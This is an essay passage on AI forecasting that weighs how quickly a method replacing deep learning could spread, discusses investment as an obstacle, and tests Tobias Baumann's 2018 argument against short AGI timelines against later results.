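Researchers' tools and habits also change slowly. A new programming language can take more than ten years to catch on, and AI developers have built their software, chips and training methods around current models. Deep learning moved faster. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by 2019 the field had mature software libraries, specialised chips and language models with more than a billion parameters. In those seven years the field gained much that a successor could reuse, such as large data centres and engineers who know how to spread a training run over thousands of chips. A change within deep learning should therefore take less time, though a very different method would benefit less from these resources.

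Investment may be a bigger obstacle. Companies earn their money from language models, and Byrnes himself expects a rival method to get little attention until it can do something language models cannot. If language models stopped improving, researchers would have more reason to look elsewhere, but investors might also stop paying for data centres. Alexander's claim that progress would resume from where it stopped depends on investors waiting while laboratories try alternatives, although a method as cheap as the one Byrnes imagines would hardly need their money.

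Tobias Baumann argued in *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) that if AGI were less than ten years away, we should be seeing ground-breaking results "all the time". He could name only one candidate in recent years, AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and he doubted that even this was exceptional. He thought a sudden acceleration would be unusual for a technology that already attracted a lot of money, and gave the example of cars, which got faster steadily. He put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1% to 2%.

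Baumann also rejected the idea that ignorance alone justifies a figure like 10%. Anyone who gave 10% each to AGI, advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and a financial collapse, and kept adding to the list, would end up nearly certain of some upheaval within ten years. This objection partly applies to Alexander's rule, which also turns ignorance into a probability, though it at least starts from a real interval between two advances.

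Baumann's ten years end in late 2028, so his forecast could still prove right, but the test he proposed now counts against it. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and reasoning models in 2024, and in 2026 AI systems solved open problems in mathematics. In the comments on his essay, another sceptic said it would be extremely impressive for an AI to learn an Atari game in about as many tries as a person needs. Astra came close to this in the ARC-AGI-3 games, at least with OpenAI's memory features. Anyone persuaded by Baumann's argument in 2018 should have shortened their timelines considerably since then.

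Nearly all of those results came from language models, however. Someone who thinks AI needs a different method should apply the same test to the alternatives, and it is hard to name a comparable result from any of them. That is evidence against a replacement within the next year or two, but it is weak because important methods can look minor at first. The Transformer, for example, was already a year old when Baumann wrote that nothing since AlphaGo had been comparable.
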